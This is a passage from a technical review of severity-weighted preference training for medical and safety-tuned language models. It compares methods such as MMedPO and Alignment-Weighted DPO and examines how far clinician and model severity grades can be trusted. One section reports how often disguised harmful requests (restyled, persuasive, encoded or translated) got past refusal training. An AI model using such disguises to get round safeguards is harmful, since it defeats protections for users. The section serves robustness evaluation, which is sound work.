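Part of the variation may arise because some models describe images more cautiously, mentioning fewer objects. Every trained model covered fewer of the objects in the AMBER images than the untrained model did. Among the four trained models, the lower a model's coverage, the fewer faulty descriptions it gave on Object HalBench. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but results on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, also fit this explanation. The three trained models with complete results were correct slightly more often than the untrained model when they answered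 "yes", but they recognised fewer of the objects that were there (about 78% instead of 79%). Their F1 scores were slightly lower than the untrained model's.

This kind of caution could be harmful in a medical model. Leaving a nodule out of a report is not a hallucination, so a severity score that covers only invented findings would not penalise it.

### MMedPO on two medical models

Kim and colleagues tested nine versions of DPO, including MMedPO, on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each model, they sampled 10,000 instructions from its training data. They compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning on the same correct answers, since DPO might help simply by showing the model more good answers.

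The table includes two versions of DPO built from MMedPO's components. Text-Hallu uses only the hallucinated answers, and Image-ROI uses only the noised scans. Accuracy is the average over three sets of questions about medical images. Completeness measures how much of the reference report the model's report supports, with half credit for partial matches.

| Training | LLaVA-Med: question accuracy | LLaVA-Med: report completeness | HuatuoGPT-Vision: question accuracy |
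|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.7% | 15.83 | 49.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.0% | 10.96 | 51.9% |
| Text-Hallu | 41.3% | 11.02 | 53.2% |
| Image-ROI | 41.0% | 11.34 | 52.4% |
| MMedPO | 40.1% | 10.82 | 51.8% |

MMedPO raised LLaVA-Med's accuracy by 1.4 points, less than the 2.3 points from supervised fine-tuning. On both LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, it led to fewer correct answers than either of its components alone. MMedPO lowered the completeness of LLaVA-Med's reports by 5.0 points, but supervised fine-tuning lowered it by almost as much (4.9), so the training examples are a more likely cause than anything specific to MMedPO. Neither method changed report completeness much on HuatuoGPT-Vision. On image captions, MMedPO raised LLaVA-Med's completeness from 9.11 to 11.38, while supervised fine-tuning raised it only to 9.66.

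These results are much less favourable than the gains over earlier preference methods that Zhu and colleagues reported, but they may not test the weights at all. The MMedPO formula in Kim and colleagues' appendix has a factor s′ in front of the loss, where the clinical relevance weight belongs, but they describe no scoring step that would produce it. If s′ was 1 for every pair, the experiment tested MMedPO's pairs without its weights. Their formula also combines the hallucinated answer and the noised scan in a single dispreferred example, whereas Zhu and colleagues' ablation tested the two separately. Combining them could by itself weaken the training signal, because a model can learn to reject the example from the noise alone, without learning anything about the false finding.

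Training length mattered more than most of the differences between methods. LLaVA-Med's accuracy with MMedPO was 40% after three epochs but 32% after four, below the untrained model's 39%. Over the same interval, accuracy with Text-Hallu fell from 41% to 38%, while accuracy with supervised fine-tuning stayed at 41%. HuatuoGPT-Vision's accuracy with MMedPO did not decline in this way. A comparison of weighted and unweighted training could therefore change simply because accuracy starts to fall sooner with one method.

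### Fewer severe misreadings without severity weights

A physician in rehabilitation medicine and a medical student also graded LLaVA-Med's output for Kim and colleagues. They called an image misreading severe if it could seriously compromise the diagnosis, and minor if it did not substantially change the clinical meaning. The table converts the published percentages into counts out of 40 captions and 40 chest X-ray reports. The counts in two of the report rows add up to only 39.

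| Training | Captions: severe | Captions: minor | Reports: severe | Reports: minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33 | 3 | 33 | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34 | 6 | 31 | 7 |
| Text-Hallu | 20 | 12 | 23 | 14 |
| MMedPO | 27 | 7 | 24 | 14 |

Text-Hallu, which has no severity or relevance weights, produced the largest shift from severe to minor misreadings. MMedPO did less well on captions and about equally well on reports. With 40 captions, the seven-case difference between them has a standard error of roughly four cases, so it isn't strong evidence that Text-Hallu is better. The untrained model's 90% rate of misreadings in captions includes both severe and minor ones, though the paper's introduction in one place gives it as the rate of severe misreadings alone.

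With plain DPO, which uses no severity weights, severe errors fell and minor ones rose. A developer who trained only a severity-weighted model and saw much the same shift might therefore credit the weights for a change that can occur without them. One possible reason for the shift is that GPT-4o's invented errors were mostly serious, so plain DPO taught the model to avoid serious errors. Another is that correcting part of a very bad description often turns a severe misreading into a minor one.

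Kim and colleagues then improved the pairs by looking for keywords in four areas: the type of scan, position (such as left or right), the body part, and how precisely the answer names a location. GPT-4o changed only the relevant words, for example "right" to "left". With plain DPO on these pairs, LLaVA-Med's question accuracy reached 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best of the nine earlier versions. The result also complicates the evidence from programming and mathematics that near misses make poor dispreferred answers, because a small error can apparently be a good training example if it isolates something the model often gets wrong.

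### Gradient-based token weights

A weighting scheme can focus training on particular errors, and it can also change the overall strength of the training signal. Neither rerun separates these two effects. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that comes closer to separating them. The weights in *GAW-PO* are unrelated to clinical severity. They apply to single tokens in the dispreferred answer and are meant to protect text that the preferred answer also needs.

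For each dispreferred token, they compute the gradient that would make the token more probable. They take its dot product with the gradient that would make the preferred answer more probable, and repeat this with the average gradient for all preferred answers in the dataset. The larger of the two products is the token's score, s_t. A high score means that pushing the token down would tend to push preferred text down as well. The weight is

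w_t = σ(−s_t / m)

where m is the largest absolute score in that answer. The ratio s_t/m always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73. Plain DPO gives every token a weight of 1. The method therefore weakens the penalty on the whole dispreferred answer, and the average weight is 0.489.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 on about 209,000 general preference pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. In their main comparison, with β = 0.1, the model trained with gradient-based weights scored 41.99 on average and the model trained with plain DPO scored 41.02. That difference is hard to interpret because the weighted model's learning rate was five times as high (10⁻⁵ compared with 2 × 10⁻⁶). When both methods used the higher rate, they performed similarly at the larger values of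 β tested.

### What uniform and random weights achieved

The methods' results diverged at small values of β, which let the model move much further from the reference. DPO's push fades to about a tenth of its starting strength at a preference gap of 30 when β = 0.1, but at a gap of 1,500 when β = 0.002. At β = 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the gradient-based weights had their best result. Dutulescu and colleagues then trained one model with a weight of 0.489 on every dispreferred token and another with weights drawn at random between 0 and 1.

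| Weights on dispreferred tokens | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) | Average of the other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 47.82 | 75.35 | 45.07 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 | 44.07 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 | 43.51 |

Uniform weights prevented the collapse and came within 2.09 points of the gradient-based weights, while random weights were 3.36 points behind. Most of the method's gain over plain DPO at this β therefore came from weakening the penalty, and a smaller part came from choosing which tokens to spare.

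More than half of the 2.09-point advantage comes from HumanEval+. Without it, the gradient-based weights lead by 1.0 point, mainly because of other programming tests, a reasoning benchmark and a test of general knowledge. The mathematics results are mixed. The HumanEval+ score is a poor basis for estimating how much well-chosen weights help, because it moved sharply after a small change to the method. When Dutulescu and colleagues used two average gradients instead of one, the score dropped to 63.01, about the same as with uniform weights, but with four or eight it was back above 75.

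Each figure is an average over three runs with different seeds. The starting checkpoint, which Dutulescu and colleagues did not train, also varies across three runs, so the seeds may have changed only the evaluation. If so, the reported standard deviations would not include variation between training runs.

The uniform control is directly relevant to HSA-DPO, whose developers compared their method only with plain DPO. Giving every token in the dispreferred answer the same weight multiplies that answer's log-ratio by a constant S, here 0.489. Dutulescu and colleagues found that such a constant can make a very large difference, at least at an extreme value of β.

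A possible reason is that S = 0.489 raises the threshold for gradient overlap, 1/S, from plain DPO's 1 to 2.04, so shared text is much less likely to lower the preferred answer's probability. HSA-DPO's average severity score would indicate whether its weights, on balance, ease this problem or worsen it.

Random weights are a less exact control because they were more uneven than the gradient-based weights as well as unrelated to the text. Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, while the gradient-based weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73 and so cannot have one above 0.23. With random weights, some tokens received almost no penalty. Shuffling the gradient-based weights among the tokens would have kept the same numbers and removed only their connection with the text.

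### Harm scores divided between reasoning and answer

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, come closer to severity weighting, because their weights come from harm scores. Their models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the aim is to make them refuse dangerous requests even when the user disguises the request. GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and of the answer separately, from 0 to 1. Writing d for the difference in harmfulness between the preferred and dispreferred versions of each part, the weight on the reasoning is

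w_reasoning = d_reasoning / (d_reasoning + d_answer)

and the answer gets the rest. The method computes a separate DPO loss for each part and adds the two with these weights.

The harm scores determine how the weight is split between the reasoning and the answer. The weights always add up to the same total, so a dangerous pair doesn't count more than a mild one. If the scores differ by 0.2 for the reasoning and 0.6 for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Differences of 0.1 and 0.3 give the same weights.

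Hu and colleagues compared the method with plain DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same data. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when they were made directly and when they were disguised in one of four ways.

| Form of the request | Plain DPO | Alignment-weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.82% | 1.82% |
| Changed writing style | 1.21% | 0.87% |
| Persuasion | 0.68% | 0.55% |
| Encoding or encryption | 4.32% | 0.11% |
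| Other languages | 1.73% | 1.36% |
| Average over all tests | 1.83% | 0.81% |

The average more than halved, but about four fifths of the improvement came from encoded requests. Plain DPO's results varied widely between encodings (standard deviation 6.5 points), which suggests that one encoding caused most of the failures. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, was 58.27% with the weights and 57.66% without.

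Results for four models are more mixed. The plain DPO models in this comparison used different preference data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. On all four models, the weighted method had a lower average attack rate and did better in other languages. But plain DPO was better against persuasion on three models and against encoded requests on three. For Llama-3.1-8B, plain DPO on this other data let no encoded requests through, so the 4.32% in the table doesn't reflect a general weakness of plain DPO. The weighted method's largest apparent gain in MMLU accuracy, from 41.45% to 54.70% on Mistral, is suspect because the plain DPO entries for Mistral and Llama 2 have identical means and standard deviations, which may be a copying error.

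Even on the same data, the methods being compared differ in both how they compute the loss and whether they use harm scores. Computing separate losses for the reasoning and the answer changes the gradient even without harm scores, because each part gets its own σ factor. A control with both weights set to 0.5 would isolate the effect of the harm scores, but Hu and colleagues report no such run.

They did vary a constant that multiplies both weights, and the average attack rate on Llama-3.2-3B stayed between 0.57% and 0.69% over a tenfold range. This would be expected if the optimiser was Adam, which largely cancels constant multipliers. Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ had a much larger effect. It cut the attack rate from 1.85% to 0.58%, a bigger change than the weights produced in the same-data comparison. The learning rate for a control run therefore needs to be chosen as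 carefully as the one for the weighted run.

### A shuffled-severity test

The equivalent test for severity weighting would keep every preference pair and severity score but shuffle the scores among the pairs. If a methotrexate overdose scored 3 and a clumsy phrase scored 1, for example, shuffling might swap the two scores. The average score, the spread and the share of pairs at any clipping limit would stay the same. If the model trained with shuffled scores made as few severe errors as one trained with the real scores, the severity judgements would have contributed nothing measurable.

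A uniform run gives every pair the average score. For HSA-DPO, it would show how much of the gain comes from changing how strongly training pushes against dispreferred answers. For a pair weight such as MMedPO's, it should be almost the same as plain DPO, again because of Adam. For a severity margin, it would give every pair the same extra gap to reach.

The shuffled run could do worse than the uniform one simply because its weights are uneven. If weights of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is 86% of the number of pairs. Real severity scores reduce it by the same amount, so they have to add enough useful information to make up for the loss. A fair test would include all three runs and plain DPO, with several random seeds and more than one shuffle.

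Shuffling scores across the whole dataset would also break any link between severity and other features of the answers. HSA-DPO's scores depend partly on length, since correct sentences lower the average. A model trained with the real scores could therefore beat one trained with shuffled scores because the real scores vary with length. Swapping scores only between answers of similar length and similar probability under the reference model would largely rule out that explanation.

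The outcome should be the number of severe errors, graded by clinicians who don't know which model wrote each answer, with minor errors and omissions counted separately. Forty cases would be far too few. Detecting a fall in severe errors from 10% to 8% of answers, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 3,200 answers per model if the answers are independent, although testing every model on the same prompts could reduce that number.

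Li and colleagues' question-asking model would be easier to test first. Its equal-cost version is already a uniform control, and its synthetic patients have known diagnoses, so no clinician has to grade the results. A shuffled control would randomly reassign the severity costs among the nine diseases during training but use the real costs for evaluation.

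## Studies of how far severity judgements can be trusted

A severity-weighted loss depends on judging both which answer in each preference pair is better and how bad the worse one is. Raters can agree on the first judgement but disagree on the second. In recent studies, clinicians agreed fairly well on whether an answer or a treatment was harmful, but there is much less evidence that they agree on the degree of harm. Checks of language-model judges often don't test how well the judges grade severity at all. Even reliable grades would not be enough, because the usual scales only rank errors, while a weighted loss also uses the numerical distances between grades.

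### Preferences without a safety advantage

Elhassan and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement from the same clinicians, who came from more than 28 countries. On each criterion, a score of −2 means dangerous or materially misleading, −1 means notable problems, 0 means mixed, +1 means good and +2 means strong. For 5,168 comparisons, Elhassan and colleagues checked whether the clinician who preferred an answer had also scored it as safer. In the table below, the column for equal scores shows the difference between the two published rates.

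| Criterion | Preferred answer scored lower | Equal scores | No advantage (total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 39.0% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 4.0% | 41.3% | 45.3% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 41.5% |

In 19.8% of the comparisons, the preferred answer had no advantage on any of these criteria. Most of the 39% to 46% are ties, so clinicians rarely chose an answer they considered less safe, but their preferences often contain no information about safety. Some ties may reflect differences too small to show on a five-point scale. The low rate of contradictions may also be an underestimate, since a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

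Ties in harmlessness scores matter when a developer attaches a severity weight to a general preference label. Suppose two answers both recommend taking methotrexate every day, which is an overdose, and a clinician gives both a −2 for harmlessness but prefers the one that is better written. A weight based on the dispreferred answer's severity would make this one of the most heavily weighted pairs in the training set, although the answers differ only in style. With a weight of 3, training on this pair would push the model three times as strongly towards the better-written answer, even though it is just as harmful.

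Basing the weight on the difference in severity avoids this. For example, a weight of 1 plus the difference would leave tied pairs at 1, so the model would still learn clarity from them without their being treated as safety examples. How often the problem arises is unclear, because the published rates don't separate ties between two dangerous answers from ties between two safe ones. The average harmlessness score was positive for all 12 models listed, so ties between acceptable answers are probably more common.

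The few votes that contradict the clinician's own scores are easier to deal with. In an adjusted ranking of the models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a vote whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. According to the rates in the table, this would change at most about 6% of the votes. A developer could apply the same rule to preference pairs before weighting them.

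It is also hard to tell which preferences were about safety. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, but the two groups overlap heavily. On a statistic where 0 means no better than guessing, the first group scored 0.588 and the second 0.551, while both groups combined with two minor features scored only 0.731. Counting completeness as a surface feature probably also understates the role of safety, because more than 80% of the severe errors in *First, do NOHARM*, which tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, were omissions.

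These comparisons show how consistent one clinician is, but not whether a second clinician would have chosen the same answer. Elhassan and colleagues describe agreement between clinicians' scores as moderate on harmlessness and lower on accuracy. Their failure rates also need some care, because the share of failing harmlessness scores ranges from 5.0% to 18.0% for single models, but a breakdown by question length gives 22.0% for short questions and 36.9% for long ones. The two analyses probably use different samples or definitions.

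### Agreement beyond chance

A high percentage of agreement can be misleading when one category is rare. Suppose two clinicians sort 100 answers into severely harmful and not severely harmful. Each labels ten as severe, but only five answers are on both lists. They also agree that 85 answers are not severe, so they agree on 90% overall. If each had picked ten answers at random, they would still agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

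Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the example, κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each clinician had labelled half of the answers as severe, the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80. The lower value is the better guide for severity weighting, because half of the answers one clinician labelled as severe would lose their extra weight if the other did the grading.

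*A cross-sectional evaluation of Large Language Model answers to dental questions* (Mysior, Mysior and colleagues, 2026) reports how well two dentists agreed on a yes-or-no judgement of harm. The dentists, apparently co-authors of the paper, independently judged 2,700 answers that six language models gave to 30 questions in Polish and English. They had a written guide and met beforehand to align their approach. Their agreement (κ) was 0.722 for harmfulness (95% confidence interval 0.688 to 0.755), but only 0.387 for hallucination, which covered any factual error or invented term. The confidence intervals may be too narrow, because the models answered the same 30 questions repeatedly.

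The dentists agreed more about harm than about facts, possibly because a dangerous home remedy is easier to notice than a wrong tooth number in a long answer. The result is encouraging for a training set that only needs to separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

Mysior and colleagues chose not to grade severity. They argue that any unsafe answer is unacceptable in a system for patients, and that grades would add subjectivity without helping to decide which answers to flag. That is reasonable for a safety filter, which only has to block an answer or let it through, but a severity-weighted loss needs grades. Their definition of harm includes both dangerous drug doses and information that conflicts with modern medical knowledge, so two dentists could agree that an answer is harmful and still disagree widely about how serious it is.

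### Clinicians grading harm

In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) evaluated Med-PaLM, a medical language model from Google. They asked clinicians to estimate how severe the harm could be if somebody acted on an answer. The options, based on a scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), were no harm, mild harm, moderate harm, severe or life-threatening injury, and death. The clinicians judged that 29.7% of the answers from Flan-PaLM, the model underlying Med-PaLM, could lead to harm, compared with 5.9% for Med-PaLM and 5.7% for answers written by other clinicians.

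Singhal and colleagues call these ratings subjective estimates and warn against assuming that the AHRQ scale is valid for this purpose, because people normally use it for incidents during health care, where they know much more about the circumstances. Even there, physicians often differ substantially about severity. An answer to an anonymous question concerns no particular patient, so one rater might choose "death" for the daily methotrexate dose because a patient could follow the advice for weeks, while another might choose "mild harm" because a pharmacist would probably notice the mistake. Each answer was rated by only one of the nine clinicians on the panel, so the study cannot show how often they would have agreed.

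The clinicians also rated the likelihood of harm separately. This could resolve some disagreements like the one over methotrexate, since the first rater could answer "death, but unlikely". A single severity score combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, and raters may weigh the two differently. The likelihood rating still assumes that somebody has acted on the answer, so it doesn't measure how often the model makes the error.

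*First, do NOHARM* provides better evidence on graded harm because three physicians independently rated every action in the benchmark, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. At least two of the three were specialists. They used a nine-point scale on which both ends represent severe harm:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The action is appropriate, and omitting it could cause severe, moderate or mild harm |
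| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain |
| 3, 2, 1 | The action is inappropriate, and taking it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm |

The headline figure of 95.5% concordance on appropriate and inappropriate actions mainly shows that the physicians agreed on whether to take the action. It is weak evidence that they agreed on severity, because three ratings count as concordant if they are within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore qualify, even though one physician expects mild harm, one moderate and one severe.

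A stricter figure is 84%, the share of actions for which two of the three ratings were identical and the third was within one point. But ratings of 8, 8 and 9 meet this standard despite including a disagreement between moderate and severe harm. Neither percentage shows how often all three physicians chose the same grade, which would be the most useful number for severity weighting. The paper's high κ values (0.804 between an automatic grader and physicians, and 0.784 between physicians) measure agreement on matching a model's answer to the listed actions, not on severity.

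The benchmark's developers acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are inherently noisy. They count an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it so, and otherwise lower it by one grade. Mysior and colleagues, who used yes-or-no labels, counted an answer as harmful if either dentist said so. The choice of rule can matter as much as the quality of the raters. Suppose each of three physicians correctly identifies 80% of severe errors, mistakes 20% of moderate errors for severe ones, and judges independently of the others. Requiring all three to agree would identify 51% of severe errors and mislabel about 1% of moderate ones, while requiring only one would identify 99% and mislabel 49%.

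| Rule for grading an error as severe | Severe errors graded severe | Moderate errors graded severe |
|---|---|---|
| One physician decides | 80% | 20% |
| Either of two physicians | 96% | 36% |
| At least two of three | 90% | 10% |
| All three | 51% | 1% |

Requiring all three physicians to agree makes sense for a benchmark meant to avoid exaggerating how often models cause severe harm. In a training set, on these assumptions, the same rule would give about half of the severe errors too little weight. Requiring only two to agree might be a better compromise. Real physicians share training and habits, so their mistakes are not fully independent and a panel helps less than the table suggests. The language models that score answers for MMedPO are even less independent because they see each other's scores.

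Graders who see only the answer also have trouble judging omissions. The physicians in *First, do NOHARM* had a list of possible actions for each case, so they could judge how dangerous it would be to leave one out. HSA-DPO's scores, however, cover only the sentences in an answer.

### Language models as severity judges

The evidence of poor agreement between model judges that *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites comes from a study by Nasser, in which each model was nevertheless strongly consistent with itself. The agreement statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.042. Like κ, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can also take account of how far apart two scores are. For numerical scores it is

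α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between two scores for the same answer, and D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole set.

Alpha can be very low even when judges agree about which errors are worse. Suppose one judge scores three errors 1, 2 and 3, and another scores the same errors 3, 4 and 5. They agree on the order of the errors and the distances between them. But their scores for each error differ by 2, so D_o is 4. D_e is also 4, so alpha is 0.

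Such a difference in level still matters for severity weighting. The first judge rates the worst error as three times as severe as the mildest, while the second rates it as only 1.67 times as severe. Suppose 30% of clinicians prefer the answer with the mildest error to the one with the worst. If each pair is weighted by the severity of the losing answer, the fitted preference for the milder answer rises to 56% with the first judge's scores but only to 42% with the second's. The model would therefore learn to favour the milder answer under the first judge and the worse answer under the second.

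Rescaling each judge's scores to the same average and spread before combining them would remove this kind of disagreement, but it would not help if the judges ranked the errors differently. An alpha of 0.042 is compatible with either problem, so a developer would also need to check the rankings.

Comparing a model's judgements with those of clinicians is more informative than checking whether models agree with each other, provided that the clinicians judge the same thing. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, uses a language model to score the severity of a simulated counsellor's harmful behaviour from 1 to 5. Two experts reviewed 100 dialogues without seeing the model's scores. Their verdicts matched the model's in 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, which the paper presents as evidence that the severity scoring captures clinically meaningful distinctions.

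The κ values are much weaker, between 0.327 and 0.387. Combined with the percentages, they imply that chance alone would produce agreement in roughly 64% to 80% of cases, presumably because most of the dialogues were harmful. The comparison also excluded dialogues that an expert judged neutral, which were probably among the hardest to judge.

More importantly, the experts only said whether a dialogue was harmful, so their verdicts can't show whether a dialogue that the model scored 5 was worse than one it scored 2. A model that recognised harm perfectly but assigned severity scores at random could do very well on this test. In a more direct test, experts would grade the same dialogues from 1 to 5, and researchers would count how often the model confused the mildest cases with the most severe.

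HSA-DPO has a similar gap. Xiao and colleagues tested whether their detection model could find and classify hallucinations in 150 human-labelled pieces of text about 54 images, but not whether it could judge their severity. The model detected hallucinations well, with an F1 score of 0.88. Its accuracy in classifying them varied from 92.5% for objects to 47.3% for relationships between objects and 31.8% for attributes such as colour. These percentages fit 37 of 40 object errors, 9 of 19 relationship errors and 7 of 22 attribute errors. Since HSA-DPO is supposed to treat an invented object as worse than a wrong colour, a model that often misses or misclassifies wrong colours may well misjudge severity too.

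The supplement to an early version of the paper also shows how GPT-4 and GPT-4V produced the grades used to train the detection model. One worked example in the instructions treats "tennis court" as a major error because the woman in the picture is in a stadium, though a stadium can contain a tennis court. When grading descriptions, GPT-4 received written labels for regions of the image instead of the image, so it might mistake an unlabelled object for an invented one.

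For questions that require reasoning about an image, the instructions allowed GPT-4V to mark at most three sentences per answer. An answer with a major error in each of its six sentences could therefore get an average severity of 1.5 instead of the true 3. This does not prove that the scores are poor overall, but their accuracy has to be assumed.

### Grades are not quantities

Even if all these problems were solved and all raters agreed on the grade for every error, the grades would still be ordinal, meaning that they rank the errors without fixing the distances or ratios between them. The table shows three ways of numbering the AHRQ grades that fit the same judgements equally well.

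| Grade | From 1 to 5 | From 0 to 4 | In powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild harm | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate harm | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 4 | 3 | 100 |
| Death | 5 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Death compared with mild harm | 2.5 times | 4 times | 1,000 times |

If a severity scale is numbered from 1, with mild harm as 2 and death as 5, a loss that uses these numbers as pair weights gives death 2.5 times the weight of mild harm. The clinicians who chose those labels did not say that one death was as bad as two and a half mild injuries. Numbering the same scale from 0 raises the ratio to 4, although their ratings are unchanged.

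The method section of the early HSA-DPO paper gives a severity scale of 1 to 4, but the paper's definitions run from 0 to 3. If these are the same four grades shifted by one, a major error counts twice as much as a minor one on the first scale and three times as much on the second.

An ordinal severity scale gives only the order of the grades, but each way of using the scores in training depends on more than their order. Pair weights depend on the ratios between scores, and a severity margin depends on the differences. If the grades are numbered from 1 to 5, for example, the step from mild to moderate harm adds as much to the margin as the step from severe injury to death. A rejected-term weight also depends on which severity is given the value 1, since the loss becomes plain DPO at that value.

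Averaging introduces another arbitrary choice, the number assigned to each severity grade. On Alqahtani and colleagues' scale, an answer with one major and two minor errors has a lower average severity than an answer with a single moderate error. *First, do NOHARM* uses weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. With those weights, the first answer would average 8.67 and the second 8, so the order would reverse even though the grades of the individual errors stayed the same.

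Like 1, 2 and 3, the weights of 1, 8 and 24 aren't measurements of harm, though they may look more realistic. The benchmark's developers tried many combinations, looking for weights that could change slightly without much effect on the ranking of the models. They chose the lowest weights that met their target, a rank correlation of 0.95 with the rankings from neighbouring weights. This is a sensible way to make a leaderboard stable, but it doesn't establish that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones.

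Weights can be unsafe for training even if the leaderboard is stable. If clinicians disagree about a pair and the model can reproduce their split, it learns to prefer the safer answer when more than 25% of them choose it at a severity ratio of 3, or more than 4% at a ratio of 24. At the higher ratio, a single dissenting vote in 20 could therefore determine what the model learns, even if that vote was a mistake. Larger ratios also reduce the effective sample size. If the three grades are equally common, it is about 57% of the number of pairs with weights of 1, 8 and 24, compared with 86% for 1, 2 and 3.

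To get ratios, a developer would have to ask clinicians something other than how severe an error is, such as how many cases of temporary nausea they would accept to prevent one case of bone-marrow failure. The answers would probably vary a good deal, and patients might give different ones, but they would at least refer to the quantity that the loss uses. Until a training set has such data, a developer could train with several numberings of the same grades, such as 1, 2, 3 and 1, 8, 24, and check whether the number of severe errors falls with each.

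## What happens when heavily weighted judgements are wrong

Random errors in severity scores mostly reduce precision, while a consistent bias changes what the model learns. The preference label can also be flipped, so that the dangerous answer is marked as preferred, and a high weight then pushes the model harder towards that answer. Most methods for resisting flipped labels reduce the influence of pairs that the model keeps getting wrong, but those pairs may include the severe errors that weighting is meant to emphasise.

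### Errors in the score

Suppose the right weight for a pair is s, but the grader gives s(1 + e), where e averages zero and is unrelated to the label. The weight multiplies the pair's loss, so the noise doesn't change the expected gradient. But it makes the weights more uneven, which divides the effective sample size by 1 + v, where v is the variance of e. If scores are typically off by 50%, v is 0.25 and the training set loses a fifth of its effective size.

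Random errors in a rejected-term weight don't average out, because the score is inside σ. They can lower or raise the average push against the wrong answer, depending on how far training has gone. In the earlier worked pair (a = 2, b = −3, β = 0.1), a correct score of 2 gives a push of 0.62. If graders instead give scores of 1 and 3 equally often, the average push falls to 0.56. Later in training, at a = 0 and b = −30, the same noise raises the average push from 0.005 to 0.024. A severity margin is also inside σ, but noise in a margin as small as Alqahtani and colleagues' would hardly matter.

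Systematic error is a problem for every form of weighting. If a grader consistently underrates one kind of error, such as omitted warning signs, the severity ratios change, and this can change which answer the weighted optimum favours. More data from the same grader would not correct it. Doubling every score does less damage because it changes only the average pair weight, which the Adam optimiser largely cancels.

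### Flipped labels with high weights

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs involve severe errors and have weight 5, while the other 900 involve mild errors and have weight 1. If 20% of the severe pairs and 5% of the mild pairs are flipped (rates invented for illustration), there are 20 severe flips and 45 mild ones, or 6.5% of all pairs.

The flipped share of the total weight is

F = Σ w_i·f_i / Σ w_i

where f_i is 1 for a flipped pair and 0 otherwise. This gives (20 × 5 + 45)/1,400, or 10.4%. The effective sample size, (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i², falls to 1,400²/3,400, or about 576.

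A developer can reduce both problems by shrinking the weights towards their mean, w̄ = 1.4:

w′ = (1 − k)·w + k·w̄

With k = ½, the weights become 3.2 and 1.2. Clipping sets a limit instead, for example a maximum of 3.

| Weights (severe, mild) | Flipped share of weight | Effective sample size | Severe pairs' share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (no weighting) | 6.5% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5, 1 | 10.4% | 576 | 36% |
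| 3.2, 1.2 (shrunk halfway) | 8.4% | 845 | 23% |
| 3, 1 (capped at 3) | 8.8% | 800 | 25% |
| 1.25, 0.75 (MMedPO's limits) | 7.3% | 966 | 16% |

Shrinking the weights halfway to their mean always removes half of the increase in the flipped share. It also cuts the variance of the weights to a quarter, which is why the effective sample size recovers quickly. With only two grades, clipping can give the same result, since only the ratio of the weights matters. With more grades, the two methods differ. If equally common errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24, shrinking halfway gives 6, 9.5 and 17.5, which keeps severe errors above moderate ones, whereas a cap of 8 would give both the same weight. Clipping is more useful if a few scores are implausibly high, because those scores would also distort the mean that shrinkage uses.

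The flipped share rises in this example only because severe pairs are flipped more often than mild ones. If both groups had the same flip rate, weighting would leave the share at 6.5%. A high weight strengthens the 80 correct severe labels as well as the 20 flipped ones, so at the start of training the net push against severe errors is still five times what it would be without weights.

The benefit may not last, because a large model can memorise individual labels. If each pair's gap grows independently, a pair with weight 5 reaches any given gap in a fifth of the training time that a pair with weight 1 needs. Early stopping, which can prevent a model from memorising flipped labels, would then give the least protection against those with the highest weights.

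Flipped labels are more dangerous when the same mistaken belief also produces the severity score. A grader who thinks that methotrexate is a daily drug might reject the weekly dose and also grade it as a serious underdose. An independent grader who scores the rejected answer correctly will give it a low severity, because in a flipped pair that answer is the good one. If the 20 severe flips in the example received a weight of 1 for this reason, the flipped share would fall to 4.9%, below the unweighted figure. Having different people or models assign labels and scores therefore offers some protection, provided they don't share the same misconceptions.

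### Losses that allow for flips

Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a technical note in 2023. With ε for the assumed flip rate, z for βΔ and ℓ(z) for −log σ(z), its loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

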